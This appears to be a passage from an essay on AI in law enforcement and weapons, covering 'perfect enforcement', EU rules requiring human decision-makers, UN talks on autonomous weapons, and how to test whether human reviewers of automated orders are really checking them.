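MiDAS comes closest of the three to a software failure, since it was wrong about most of the people it accused. But fraud requires intent, and people decided that a program could infer intent from an unanswered message. Today's language models might avoid most of the errors in Australia and Michigan, because they could read payslips, phone an employer and find out that a woman had lost her job in June. But if the rule itself were bad, they could only refuse to apply it or apply it to everyone.

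### Perfect enforcement

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Kolt (2026) discusses applying a rule to everyone as "perfect enforcement", a term from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. Police and tax inspectors currently miss most minor offences because they have limited time and attention. Kolt thinks AI agents working at superhuman speed could for the first time detect and punish even the smallest offences.

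An AI that caught every offender would in effect change the law without anyone voting on it. Suppose a city fines speeding drivers $200 and catches one in a hundred. Speeding then costs a driver $2 each time, on average. If an AI catches everyone, it costs $200. Lawmakers may well have set the fine that high because they expected most drivers to get away with it.

Kolt worries more about dissent. People resist unjust laws partly by breaking them, which is very hard if every breach leads to immediate punishment. People who want to challenge a law in court might also face penalties before a judge hears them.

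The history of American laws against gay sex shows how limited enforcement can help people change a law. In 1998 police in Houston arrested John Lawrence and Tyron Garner in Lawrence's bedroom under the Texas law, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 2003. By then, gay people had spent decades living together, organising and changing their neighbours' minds, often in states where their relationships were criminal. They could do so because police seldom enforced these laws inside people's homes. An AI that detected every offence would have put many of the campaigners in prison before they could change many minds. But the arrest also gave the court a case to decide, so a law that nobody enforces can be hard to remove too.

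A serious argument for full enforcement is that partial enforcement leaves officials to choose whom to stop, and they often choose people who are poor or belong to a minority. An AI that fined a minister's son as reliably as anyone else would be fairer in that respect. It might also speed up reform, because powerful people would feel the effects of bad laws. Ulysses Grant argued in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement was the best way to get a bad law repealed. This works for speed limits that annoy everyone, but not for a law that burdens only a small group, because the majority can enforce it perfectly without being affected.

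But enforcement can be fair without catching everyone. A city could have its AI check one in a hundred drivers at random, without knowing who they are, and publish how it drew the sample. That would remove most of the favouritism and keep the average amount drivers pay in fines the same as before. Few people would want enforcement to skip cases at random for crimes such as murder, so the case for limiting enforcement applies mainly to minor offences and to laws about speech, protest and private life.

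Perfect enforcement also gives great power to whoever controls the AI. Kolt warns that companies might direct it to ignore laws that hurt their business, and authoritarian governments might use it against critics. AI agents that also write the rules could change them faster than people can learn them, or set standards no human can meet. Kolt thinks rules that adapt to each situation in real time would hardly count as law, because nobody could know them in advance.

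### Where European law requires a person

Much of public law assumes that a human makes the decisions. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that the American doctrines of due process, delegation and judicial review all presuppose human officials. European lawmakers have begun to make this assumption explicit.

The EU's AI Act bans using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban would rule out picking 1,000 potential attackers by age, address and temperament. An AI could still help detectives assess a man who has sent his former partner death threats, because their assessment would already rest on facts about what he did.

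The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in an emergency, when police must apply within 24 hours. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone.

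For other "high-risk" systems, including many that police use, the Act requires human overseers who understand the system's limits, know that people tend to trust machines too much, and can overrule or stop it. Two qualified people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. But national or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration and border control where it seems disproportionate. Mistakes in these areas are the most likely to end in force. The bans already apply, but the oversight duties do not yet. Neither covers systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

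Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a state can still automate a penalty if it passes such a law. Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

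The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could have an employee approve every decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even when the lender makes the final choice.

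### Weapons that choose their targets

No comparable rule yet exists for war. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the particular strike. The person who activates it may not know whom it will hit, when, or where.

The laws of war already apply to these weapons, but a machine may have difficulty following them. These laws forbid attacking an enemy who is wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that current technology does not understand such signals in context the way a human does. The liability condition on defensive force also applies here. A soldier who puts his hands up regains his protection from attack, so the weapon must be able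 to recognize surrender.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on one, while the United States suggested spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

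The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel had weakened the text.

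A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, but the weapons treaty works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up the rest. Frustrated governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on landmines. The United States never joined that ban, though it reduced its stockpiles over time. A treaty without the countries that build autonomous weapons might put slight pressure on their reputations, but it wouldn't require them to have a human approve attacks.

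### When a human approval is a real check

Requiring a person to sign off on each strike or arrest doesn't guarantee the human control over life-and-death decisions that the Red Cross and many campaigners want. In Michigan, nearly half the findings made with some human involvement were wrong. That was about half the error rate of the fully automated cases, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the Netherlands, according to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed high-risk applications weren't told why the model had given those applications high scores, so they couldn't tell whether the scores were justified.

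A reviewer needs to see the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion, including any evidence against it, and needs enough time to read it all. She also has to be able to refuse without damaging her career, and the arrest has to wait until she has decided. If she relies on a second AI to summarise the file, that system shouldn't be a copy of the first.

A more accurate AI can make a human reviewer's job harder. Suppose an AI issues 10,000 detention orders and 2% are wrong. If the reviewer catches half of those 200 mistakes, 100 innocent people are detained. If a better AI makes only ten mistakes, she will see about a thousand sound orders for every bad one, and she may stop checking them carefully. Even if she then catches nothing, ten innocent people are detained instead of 100. But if a faulty update corrupts the AI, or someone in the ministry does so deliberately, she will approve those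 orders too.

An approval rate of 99.9% can't show whether a human reviewer is paying attention, since a careful reviewer of a good system would have the same rate. An inspector could find out by adding false cases to the reviewer's queue, such as an order against a man who was in hospital at the time of the crime, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. The inspector would have to withdraw any false orders the reviewer approved before anyone carried them out. An agency that wants its human approvals to count as a safeguard should be willing to publish the results of these tests.

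Some decisions to use force leave no time for human review. A ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down a missile, so people can only set limits beforehand on where, when and at what the system may fire. Those limits can be enough when the targets are missiles over open sea. They are a much less convincing safeguard for a drone over a town, because nobody can know in advance which of the people below will be surrendering when it arrives.
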